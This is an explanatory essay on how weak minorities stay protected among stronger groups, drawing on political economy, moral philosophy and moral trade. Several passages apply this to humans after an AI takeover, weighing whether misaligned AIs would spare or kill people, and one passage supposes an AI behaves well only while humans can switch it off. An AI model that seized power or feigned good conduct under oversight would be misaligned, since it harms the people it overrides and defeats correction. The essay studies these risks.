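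Each buyer can therefore hold out for rules that serve both. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such rules must be public, clear, stable and general, and that the process for applying them must be open to each buyer's evidence and arguments. Otherwise a buyer could not predict whether supporting the rules today would bring protection later. Two groups could live under such a law while disagreeing about a great deal.

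However, Hadfield and Weingast specify that the law needs to protect only those who are essential to enforcing it. One of their examples of legal order without a specialised enforcement agency is ancient Athens, where citizens kept slaves. If a third buyer were too small for its boycott to hurt the seller, the other two could leave it out of the rules and lose nothing.

### Officials who may outlast the ruler

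A ruler also depends on the people who carry out his orders. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials decide how much effort to put into each order. If they carry out an illegal order, they risk punishment after the ruler loses power. Their effort helps keep him in power, so the risk to each official depends on what the others do.

In their numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal order. An illegal order has two stable outcomes. If officials expect each other to work hard, their effort is about 1.88 and each has roughly a 3% chance of punishment. If they expect each other to make little effort, their effort falls to 0.59 and the chance of punishment rises to about 84%, which makes low effort the sensible choice.

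The ruler weighs this loss of effort against getting the policy he wants. If he expects officials to work less when he breaks a law, he will obey it as long as the policy he gives up is worth no more than 1.41 to him, measured in the same units as effort. If he expects them to work hard anyway, that limit falls to 0.12. Most of the law's effect in this example therefore comes from what officials expect of one another. A widely known ban on torture could restrain a ruler by changing those expectations, without making any punishment harsher.

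Dragu and Polborn illustrate this with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Rulers lost power in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the protesters, and kept it in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. But these were mass protests, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a large crowd may still obey an order to use force against a small, unpopular group.

Officials who wrong a minority have reason to fear punishment only if a later government is likely to care. Greece prosecuted police and soldiers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Chile and Argentina did not begin convicting officials by the hundreds until more than twenty years after their dictatorships ended. If every likely successor shares the ruler's contempt for the minority, officials can expect almost no punishment, and the threat of it does not protect the minority.

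### Sharing power to make a promise credible

A stationary bandit could gain by promising to take less, but only if his subjects believed him. *A Model of Equilibrium Institutions* (Guimarães and Sheedy, 2012) argues that sharing power can make the promise credible.

In one model, an elite sets the taxes and rules, and any group willing to fight hard enough can overthrow it. Suppose the elite promises to let farmers keep part of what they gain by digging canals. Once the canals exist, members of the elite would like to scrap the rules and take all the gains. Bribing some of them to stay loyal does not solve this, because the money must come from other people, who then have more reason to rebel.

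A larger elite solves this problem because it gives more people a reason to defend the existing rules. If fifteen people hold power and a new regime would have room for only ten, at least five of them will lose their positions in a coup. Even if the extra members aren't farmers and don't care about farmers, they protect the farmers' property because their own positions depend on the same rules.

Farmers can therefore be fairly secure without having any power, but their protection is incomplete. Each new member of the elite demands the same income as others of equal strength, so the existing members must give up part of theirs. This makes them reluctant to share power. In equilibrium they admit too few people, taxes on investment stay too high, and the farmers dig fewer canals than would be best for the economy. Guimarães and Sheedy see the same reluctance in the Stuart kings of England, who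 stubbornly resisted sharing power with Parliament.

The elite shares power in this model because it wants people to invest. It would have no such reason to protect a minority whose members owned valuable land but would not produce more if they felt secure. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) derives features of constitutional government from a leader's need for reliable supporters. A leader gains supporters by giving them a court that can bring him down if he cheats them, but here too the protection is limited, because people whose support he does not need get no such court.

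### Delay, cost and a visible line

Supermajority rules, courts and federalism leave the majority its power, but can make that power slower and harder to use against a minority. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* cites Douglass North and Weingast's point that the same rule has very different effects depending on whether the sovereign can easily revise it. To strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the Constitution, the other states would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so thirteen states could stop them. Delay also gives the intended victims time to find allies or leave.

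A high voting threshold helps a small minority only if enough other people vote with it. Such a threshold can even do harm. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a two-thirds rule hurt the weakest member.

Courts help mainly by publicly declaring which acts are illegal, so that each official and each group knows the others have heard the same ruling. This can start the joint resistance in Weingast's game or the foot-dragging in Dragu and Polborn's. The Supreme Court ruled for Amish parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, but its rulings did not prevent the removal of the Cherokee.

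*Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that lower-level officials in a federal republic owe their positions to local politics. A national majority would need some of these officials to carry out a seizure, but it cannot simply replace them, so a group that is small in the country but dominant in one region can elect officials who will obstruct orders against it. A scattered minority gains much less, and federalism may even expose it to a hostile local majority, as it did enslaved people in the American South.

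### One law for everyone, or a law among the strong

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that we should prefer law to values when dealing with AI. His students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop wanted them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that people forced to emigrate would look for a country with friends, cheap goods, demand for their skills and safety from theft and violence, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey about values.

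Hanson argues that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, as they should want immigrants to be. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be like people who retire to a foreign country. They will have little work to offer and will need the inhabitants to respect their property. People should then care most that robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. In a very rich world, human savings could pay for a comfortable life on the margins, whatever the robots valued.

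One reader asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law could not also give them other good values. If engineers can do neither, Hanson's law has to be self-enforcing, meaning the robots must have their own reasons to keep it. Another reader objected that the law would have to prevent anyone from centralising power.

The comparison with retirement also assumes advantages that humans among much stronger AIs might lack entirely. Local people expect to retire too, and a foreign pensioner can go to court and may have a home government that will complain.

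The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a much less hopeful comparison, a city legally governed by mice. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would come to hold nearly all the power there, because nothing keeps the law in place, but they do not claim to know when or how the mice would lose control. No human needs a mouse's help to resist another human, so the mice are not essential enforcers in Hadfield and Weingast's sense.

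The city is a harder test than Hanson's proposal has to pass, since his retirees own savings but do not govern. But even if the mice owned only one garden and governed nothing, no one would have a self-interested reason to defend them unless seizing the garden made human property less secure, and according to the hen argument, it would not.

Hanson and his critics therefore disagree about whether the strong are better off under one law for everyone or a separate law for themselves. To create a separate law, the strong must agree on who belongs to their group, disentangle the property of the weak from shared companies and contracts, and settle the disputes that follow. Suppose humans receive 0.01% of what AIs and humans together produce each year. A separate law that let the AIs take this share would leave them worse off if it cost them more than 0.01% of output each year. If humans received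 half of all output, the AIs would gain from such a law even if it cost them 49% of output.

History gives little support to the idea that one law for everyone is usually less burdensome than separate laws. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) observe that almost all known societies with political hierarchies have had laws that privileged their elites. In their model, an elite that gives up these privileges and accepts the same punishments as everyone else commits itself to contributing more. Ordinary people then have more to gain from continued cooperation, so they work harder too. The elite chooses equality when this extra work is worth more to it than its privileges.

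An elite that can inflict only weak punishments depends more on people's voluntary effort, which makes equality before the law more attractive to it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this argument to interpret reforms in Athens in the sixth century BC and in nineteenth-century Britain. The result is discouraging for a weak minority, because a majority that becomes better at coercion has less reason to accept the same law as the minority.

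A single written law may also hide unequal treatment. *A Dynamic Model of Authoritarian Social Control* (Lagunoff, 2024) describes a ruler who wants citizens to conform to a norm but sees their behaviour only imperfectly. When two citizens appear to have behaved the same way, the ruler punishes the poorer or more dissident one more harshly. Wealthier citizens get lighter punishments because harsh ones would make them comply more than the ruler wants. Hanson's retirees would thus need AI judges who apply the law to them as they do to other AIs.

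These rulers want effort or conformity from the people they govern. Retired humans would have no useful effort to offer, so AIs would lack the gain that leads Acemoglu and Wolitzky's elite to accept equality. Their reason for keeping a shared law would then have to come from their dealings with each other. That reason would be weak once AIs did most of their business under newer rules and had taken over the work of police and judges, because they could then drop the old law without disturbing much that they cared about.

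## Moral norms, respect and the price of leaving others alone

A majority that would lose nothing by dropping a law may still keep it because its members care about the people the law protects or think it wrong to harm them. The philosopher David Hume doubted that such feelings amount to justice. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." *Hume on Resentment* interprets this passage as making rough equality a condition of justice.

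Hume argues that rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. If goods were unlimited, or if everyone loved strangers as much as themselves, nobody would need such rules. After a shipwreck or in a starving city, people would ignore them to survive. Rules protecting powerless creatures would be just as useless to the strong, who could take what they wanted without suffering for it.

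Kindness is then the creatures' only protection, and Hume gave a reason to doubt that it is enough. He wrote that Europeans, imagining that they stood in this position towards Native Americans, abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. He was more hopeful about women, because although men could keep them in slavery by acting together, he thought that women's charm and skill in dealing with men usually broke up the alliance. If he was right, personal ties between the strong and the weak can protect people who could not defend themselves by force.

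### Care, respect and fear of punishment

Suppose a small sect refuses modern medicine. A majority that cares about the sect's welfare might treat its members by force, while one that respects their autonomy would leave them alone, even if some died of curable diseases. If people in the majority only fear punishment for breaking a norm against coercion, they will leave the sect alone while someone is watching. All of these motives may protect the lone selfish person in Barnett's example, but a growing gap in power affects each differently.

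Care for a minority does not depend on what the minority can do in return, and it takes a smaller share of the majority's resources as the majority grows richer. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around after losing their economic use because some people like them. But care protects a minority only if it is for the members who already exist, and it is possible to care about welfare without caring about them in particular. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, observes that a utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn human bodies into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

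Respect for autonomy limits what the majority may do to others, however much it would gain. In the inequality behind the simple prediction, strict respect makes *m* larger than any possible *g*, so a larger gain does not override it, as it might override a weak wish to help. This protects the minority only if the majority counts it among those who have rights, which the Europeans in Hume's example did not do.

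When one group is far more powerful than another, fear of punishment can restrain it only if someone other than the victim can punish. A person who would happily rob the weak may hold back because his neighbours would shun him. But if the neighbours would also gain from robbery, they may prefer to drop the norm against it.

A single superintelligence that had taken over would have no neighbours on Earth, though it might fear powers elsewhere. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares the sunlight Earth needs to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. One reader asked whether Arnault would kill his own mother for $77 if other billionaires might find out. They would see that he betrays people who have done a lot for him, and would be warier of dealing with him. An AI might likewise hesitate to kill the species that made it, because it could one day meet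 an alien AI of equal strength. Suppose it would lose 1% of everything it had if it became known for treachery. If sparing Earth took 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, doing so would be worthwhile if killing humans raised the chance of that loss by more than about one in 22 million.

That is a very low threshold, but the true chance could be even lower. Another reader replied that humans would be like rocks to such an AI, since they could not negotiate with it. An alien AI that saw humans the same way would have no more reason to distrust an AI that killed them than people have to distrust a farmer who takes his hen's eggs. It might even think less of an AI that wasted sunlight on humans.

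### Justice among unequals

Philosophers still disagree about whether justice covers Hume's creatures. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), grounds morality in mutual advantage. He argues that self-interested people do best by becoming people who keep fair agreements, because others can partly detect who is trustworthy and will cooperate only with trustworthy people. Gauthier accepts that where power is very unequal, the stronger side may benefit most by coercing the weaker, and that his theory then gives the stronger side no reason to stop. Animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside this kind of morality.

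Gauthier's theory does offer some protection to people whose willing cooperation the strong want. In one of his stories, masters free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving, so that the masters no longer have to coerce them. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because they were coerced. A majority that wants people to cooperate without force therefore has to offer terms they would accept without it. As with trade, this does not help people if the majority wants only their land.

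Brian Barry contrasted mutual advantage with impartiality in *Theories of Justice* (1989). On the impartial view, rules are just if people could reasonably accept them when nobody used superior power to get better terms. The strong keep these rules because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others. Barry thought that a theory with no objection to exploiting the powerless had missed the point of justice. His view covers Hume's creatures, but it restrains only a majority that already wants to act fairly. Gauthier tries to persuade people who have no such wish, but he can only do so when the other side has something to offer.

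Many societies protect people with severe disabilities who could never retaliate or return the help, which suggests that the wish to act fairly can restrain the strong. The evidence is imperfect because disabled people often have relatives who would object to mistreatment, and anyone may become disabled.

John Rawls also considered whether restraint outlasts a change in power in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Toleration between them was a truce, or modus vivendi, which either side would have abandoned if it became dominant. In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people with different faiths and philosophies support the same basic rights for moral reasons found within their own views, so they continue to support those rights even if their own group becomes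 dominant.

While power is balanced, a truce can look exactly like toleration on principle. An AI that treats people well while they can still switch it off might do so on principle or only because of that threat. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice. Rawls thought that a truce could develop into an overlapping consensus as people came to value the institutions they lived under. A majority that became dominant within a few years might not have time to develop those values.

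### How little care is enough

Let *x* be the minority's share of all resources and *s*(*x*) its satisfaction with that share. The majority gives a weight of 1 − *e* to its own use of resources and a weight of *e* to the minority's satisfaction. It therefore chooses *x* to maximise

(1 − *e*)(1 − *x*) + *e* *s*(*x*)

If the minority's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its share, *x*, a small increase in the share adds satisfaction at the rate 1/*x*. The majority keeps giving until *e*/*x* equals 1 − *e*, so the share it prefers to give is *e*/(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.000001, the minority gets about one millionth of everything. But if satisfaction rises in proportion to the share, the majority gains *e* and loses 1 − *e* for each unit it hands over, so it gives nothing unless *e* is more than one half.

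The logarithm may overstate the majority's generosity because it treats having nothing as infinitely bad. The formula for satiable values, *x*/(*x* + *k*), treats it as only finitely bad. With that formula, the best share is √(*ek*/(1 − *e*)) − *k*, and the majority gives nothing if *e*/(1 − *e*) is below *k*. The table uses the earlier figures of about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars and one star for half satisfaction.

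| Weight on the minority (*e*) | Logarithmic satisfaction | Satiable satisfaction | Proportional satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 400 trillion stars | 20 million stars | nothing |
| One trillionth | 400 million stars | 20,000 stars | nothing |
| 10⁻²¹ | 0.4 of a star | nothing | nothing |

Slight care could thus make a satiable minority rich, while a resource-hungry one would get nothing from it.

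Sparing Earth is closer to a single yes-or-no choice. If it means giving up a fraction *c* of all resources and takes the minority from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction, the majority spares Earth when *e*/(1 − *e*) is more than *c*. Christiano guesses that an AI could gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. A weight of one millionth would then be at least a thousand times the weight needed.

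A majority that leaves people alone must also use resources to guard against them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans could build a second superintelligence, and that killing them might be easier than watching them. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make this danger negligible with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several AI guards for every human would need few resources compared with feeding that human.

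These sums all assume that *e* stays the same as the majority gets richer. A critic of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an agent who cares slightly need not have a constant *e*. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer one more galaxy to either. If it values Earth as much as half a galaxy, *e* shrinks as more galaxies come within reach. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He thinks people often have motives like this, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

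A norm against killing can be much stronger than the wish to help. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes an AI that gets 1,000 points from using a star itself and 10 points from letting humans use it, and loses one point for each human it kills. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never give those people a star to use, because it gets a hundred times more points from using the star itself. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce such preferences.

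Greenblatt is much more optimistic. He puts the chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, counting the possibility that outsiders such as aliens would compensate them for it. He thinks there is around a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to them, or they might never get round to such a minor goal. They might also be in an industrial race with each other, in which any AI that slowed down to spare humans would lose a large share of what they were competing for. Like Hume's shipwreck, such a race could override a restraint that would be easy to keep under less pressure. Combining these guesses, Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is sufficient.

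### Whether misaligned AIs would care at all

The Arnault comparison was meant to show that an AI would need a motive to spare people, however few resources that took. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time to random causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky also points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even if the solar system were small.

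Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example because he does give to charity. One put his gifts at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77, so someone who expected a very rich man to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. But Arnault's gifts help only the people he chooses, and if he had divided the money equally among everyone on Earth, each person would have received about one cent. Another reader added that caring a little may not be enough. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival, but if other AIs were taking the Earth apart, air and a habitat would cost far more.

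Yudkowsky intended the example to refute only the argument from the size of the solar system. Christiano and Soares discussed at length whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about people. Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend resources on helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on this. A trillionth would be only about $100 a year for all of humanity, and people already spend much more than that on strangers and the natural world.

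Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and they have some of this kindness. Christiano therefore found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less. A mind with many varied preferences is more likely to include a kind one, and selection hardly acts against a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. AIs also learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers train them to behave kindly, whereas no one designed humans to be kind.

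Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who had helped them, and used empathy to predict what others would do. Christiano answered that if many separate factors contribute to kindness, it looks less like a fluke, since other kinds of mind will probably have some factors of their own. He took a different objection more seriously. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to notice when kindness did not benefit them, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. This could remove kindness, but only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

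The human example is also less encouraging than Christiano's figures suggest. One critic pointed out that human kindness depends on who people count as their own, and that people have often shown none to outsiders. A species can devote a millionth of its resources to the weak and still exterminate one weak group. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict among AIs, in which a lead of a few days could bring one of them a much larger share of everything.

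Soares argued that AIs might care about humans and still harm them, because there are very many ways to care about weak agents and few of them would turn out well for humans. An AI might grant people's wishes, for instance, and all but the most careful people would wreck their lives with what they wished for. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if humans met a young alien species, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

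Christiano replied that people who try to help someone usually notice if that person hates the result, and then try something else. They can do this without a perfect theory of what the person would want after endless reflection. Soares shifted his view slightly in response, and came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and change them to suit itself instead of killing them.

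In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who wanted to preserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change humans in similar ways. Or it might count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

The two sides seem to assume different things about how an AI comes to care. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compares an AI that cares slightly to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, since somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. The argument is strong if engineers must specify kindness exactly, but weaker if AIs pick up a workable version from human examples, as children do. Even then, a version that works while people can complain and correct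 it might not work once they can't.

### Respect for autonomy as an aim

Carlsmith argues that "niceness", which he describes as giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake, could make a future run by others much better for the weak. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, he sets out the conditions for this. The strong agent must find the help worth giving despite its other priorities, since someone might wish every ant well and still never act on it. The weak agent's values must not require so many resources that a small gift makes almost no difference to it. The strong agent must also know how to help, want to help in that way, and avoid imposing its own tastes.

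This last requirement is the one that worries Soares. Respect for autonomy makes it easier to meet, because the majority does not have to work out what the minority would want if it can let the minority decide. One reader of the exchange with Christiano suggested that people who feared harming an alien species by helping it could leave it alone. An AI using most of the Sun's light would find it harder to leave humans alone. It might have to build them a new habitat, and could not avoid making some choices about how they would live.

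In reply to Carlsmith, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that respect for the autonomy of others could be one of an agent's strongest aims. Such an agent might want others to run their own part of the world and even help them defend it. Agents who shared this aim could cooperate to protect each other's boundaries, while each pursued its own values as hard as it liked within its own. Value fragility would then be much less of a threat, because nobody would optimise the whole future for a single set of values. The commenter was unsure whether the aim would last, since an agent might reject it after thinking for long enough.

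People already treat each other this way to some extent. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money making paperclips and fill their houses with them. Their neighbours may find this a sad waste, but a liberal society would not confiscate the paperclips for that reason, because it lets people do what they want with their own property as long as they don't harm anyone. Carlsmith thinks the same attitude should extend to peaceful AIs with strange goals.

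The condition about harm could turn out badly for humans. Carlsmith would not allow people to torture children, or digital minds, in the privacy of their homes. Yudkowsky once asked the podcast host Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by slow-moving aliens who practise something like factory farming, and suggested that Fridman would want to change their world. Humans practise factory farming, so an AI that respected autonomy but cared about animals could likewise have a reason to interfere with humans.

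A minority with secure boundaries may still get little of what lies outside them. Carlsmith supposes that the paperclip sect, by working hard and trading honestly, becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. It never robs or harms anyone, and other people keep homes and land that are ample by today's standards, but the sect turns most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he sees a great moral difference between claiming empty galaxies that nobody owned and killing people for what they have. Respect for boundaries gives a minority no claim to those galaxies, so to influence what happens there it would have to settle them first or offer the majority something in return.

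## What a small share of power is worth when values can be traded

Someone with nothing to trade has to hope that the people in power will produce something worthwhile for their own reasons. This hope underlies Carlsmith's question in *Value fragility and AI takeover* of whether an agent has less to fear from many rulers than from one if none of them has exactly its values. People often feel that it does, but Carlsmith could not find a strong argument for this and asked readers to supply one.

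### When nobody in power has your values

The powerful agents might divide up the universe and optimise their own portions as hard as a lone ruler would. Where a lone ruler would have made only paperclips, several might make paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for someone who values none of these. Or they might all gain by combining their goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest AIs could, and then act just like a single ruler whose values differ slightly from A's. Carlsmith notes that this is a prediction about how real agents would behave and needs its own evidence. Wars and failed negotiations suggest that people often fail to achieve such gains.

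Having more rulers raises the chance that one of them shares A's values, but in that case A's values would have some power after all. And if small differences in values matter as much as value fragility implies, an exact match is unlikely even among many rulers.

In a reply to Carlsmith, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that when several agents share power, each is under pressure to be considerate, because the others want consideration and so reward it and penalise its absence. Many of the values people hold are, like considerateness, ones they want others to have. A lone ruler whose values are slightly wrong also has nobody to correct them, while a group with different viewpoints is less likely to overlook something important. Cotton-Barratt concluded that value is somewhat fragile but not extremely so, and that having more than one attempt at getting it right helps a good deal.

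The argument about diverse viewpoints could help A even if A is powerless. The argument about social pressure is weaker, because a powerless A can neither reward nor punish anyone. Social pressure gives the powerful a reason to treat each other well, which benefits A only if they extend that consideration to outsiders or if A values other people being treated well. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would gain nothing from it.

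In Barnett's answer to Carlsmith, the selfish person keeps a small part of the world to run by their own values, whereas A has no part at all. This matters because even a tiny share gives its owner something to trade.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Neither persuades the other, but both think the deal makes the world better.

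People with opposite views can also trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their gifts will roughly cancel out. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, and he would have $9,000 left for his campaign.

Small political groups have used moral trade to get things they didn't have enough votes to win alone. Ord mentions independent senators who hold the balance of power and support several government bills in return for one policy they care about. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Gore got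 a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% his party needed for federal funding.

Suppose a society has a million units of resources and a minority owns 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The majority has a blood sport that the minority considers an atrocity. The majority barely cares about the sport and would give it up for 200 units, about 0.02% of what it owns. The minority would pay up to 600 to end it. Both sides gain at any price in between. At a price of 400, each is better off by the equivalent of 200 units. If the minority also had only one vote in a thousand, it would have had no chance of winning a referendum to ban the sport.

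This trade is possible because the two sides have different priorities. If the majority loved the sport enough to demand 1,200 units for giving it up, the minority could not end it, however strongly it felt, because it owns only 1,000. The majority might also hold out for nearly 600, which would leave the minority hardly better off.

The commitment problem arises here too, because the majority could take the 400 units and bring back the sport a year later. The minority would be safer paying 40 a year, because it could stop as soon as the sport resumed. Ord also suggests that both parties put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal. That works between friends or fellow citizens, but a majority that controls the courts could take its deposit back.

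A harder problem is what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. The minority would likewise waste its 400 units if the blood sport was already dying out. No contract can protect it against this, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the deal. Payment may even encourage the practice, because people with no interest in the sport might take it up in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord isn't very worried about this, because people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers made things worse.

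### How much of what they want both sides can get

Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. In its paper *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suppose that only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. They ask whether trade could still lead to a future with most of the value possible by that view's standards.

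In one thought experiment, most people want a comfortable, common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants the greatest total well-being. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they could want. The minority might be able to get those galaxies for little in return because the majority hardly cares about them. For example, suppose the minority starts with 0.1% of the stars in each of four billion galaxies, including 100 million stars in the Milky Way. If the majority would trade a whole distant galaxy for each of those Milky Way stars, the minority could increase its share of the distant galaxies from 0.1% to about 2.6%.

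A resource-hungry minority can do well if the majority is satiable. It does badly if the majority is resource-hungry too, because the majority wants distant galaxies as much as the minority does and won't give them up for little in return. A satiable minority has much less need to trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend ensuring that easily satisfied views get the small share they need.

Two resource-hungry groups can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a similar example of two people who each own a galaxy, one of whom wants pleasure and the other freedom. Even if both galaxies became almost perfect by both standards, each owner would only have doubled what they had.

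A small owner could gain proportionally more from trade. Suppose the lover of freedom has one galaxy and the lover of pleasure has a thousand, and a society designed for pleasure could offer half as much freedom as one designed for freedom by giving up 5% of its pleasure. The lover of freedom could trade their galaxy for this change in up to twenty of the other's galaxies, and would get ten galaxies' worth of freedom instead of one. But if the change meant losing half the pleasure, one galaxy would make up for the loss in only two, and the lover of freedom would gain nothing. There is probably no useful compromise between paperclips and staples, since the same wire can't be both.

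People with similar values don't always make good trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist, because the two believers want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

### Threats between value systems

In the blood-sport example, the majority would have kept the sport for its own enjoyment even if the minority had never existed. Suppose instead that nobody enjoys the sport, and the majority spends 10 units setting it up only because the minority will pay to stop it. The minority might hand over as much as 600 units just to restore the original situation, and the majority could invent another cruelty the following year.

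In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In a trade, by contrast, each side is glad that the other was there to trade with.

People with strong moral concerns are easy to threaten because others can harm what they care about with few resources. A weak minority may be unable to threaten anyone in return, and it may also consider threats wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing than others to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

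Even a few threats, if carried out, could spoil a very good future. Suppose a harm counts a hundred times as much as a good made with the same resources. Spending 1% of all resources on harms would then outweigh the good done with the other 99%. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough judgements of whether trade would lead to a future with most of the value possible on a given view. Some views put a ceiling on how good the future can be, while on others it keeps getting better as people use more resources well.

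| How the view counts value | People spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, harms not much weightier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, harms much weightier | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| No ceiling, harms not much weightier | Unlikely unless other groups' values are compatible | The same |
| No ceiling, harms much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other groups' values are compatible |

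Views that add up goods and harms separately are especially vulnerable to threats, because harms can keep making the total worse after goods have reached their maximum value.

A law against such threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. They admit they have not studied threats in depth, and there is little public research on them, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them. This is a serious gap in the case for trade, because the stronger side can usually make threats more easily than the weaker side can resist them.

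### Objecting to what others do at home

Dividing resources works well for values that concern only what happens in one's own portion. People who want a quiet valley to live in can be happy there whatever their neighbours do. But if they also abhor slavery and control 0.1% of the world, they can forbid it only in that 0.1%, and it can continue everywhere else.

People who mainly want to prevent suffering may care more about what others want than about how much they own themselves. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith observes that such a person would be fairly content with a universe full of paperclips, staples or rocks. They could be satisfied with no power if those in power wanted only such things, but could own half the universe and still be horrified by suffering in the other half.

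They could pay others to stop, as the minority did with the blood sport, but the price rises as the majority expands. If the majority settles four more worlds and holds the sport on each of them, it will want at least 1,000 units to give up the sport everywhere, which is all the minority owns unless its wealth has also grown.

Majorities also object to what minorities do at home. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, people could ban something they don't much value but a minority values highly. The minority might be able to buy an exemption for very little if the majority is indifferent, but may be unable to afford one if the majority finds the activity abhorrent.

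The law may also prevent such deals. Several of the vote-swapping websites closed because their owners feared prosecution, and a federal appeals court ruled the practice legal only in 2007. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It shut down before making any trades, and Ord presumes the reason was unresolved questions about election law. People may also be uneasy about exchanging something sacred for money, and Ord suggests that a separate currency, usable only for moral services, might help.

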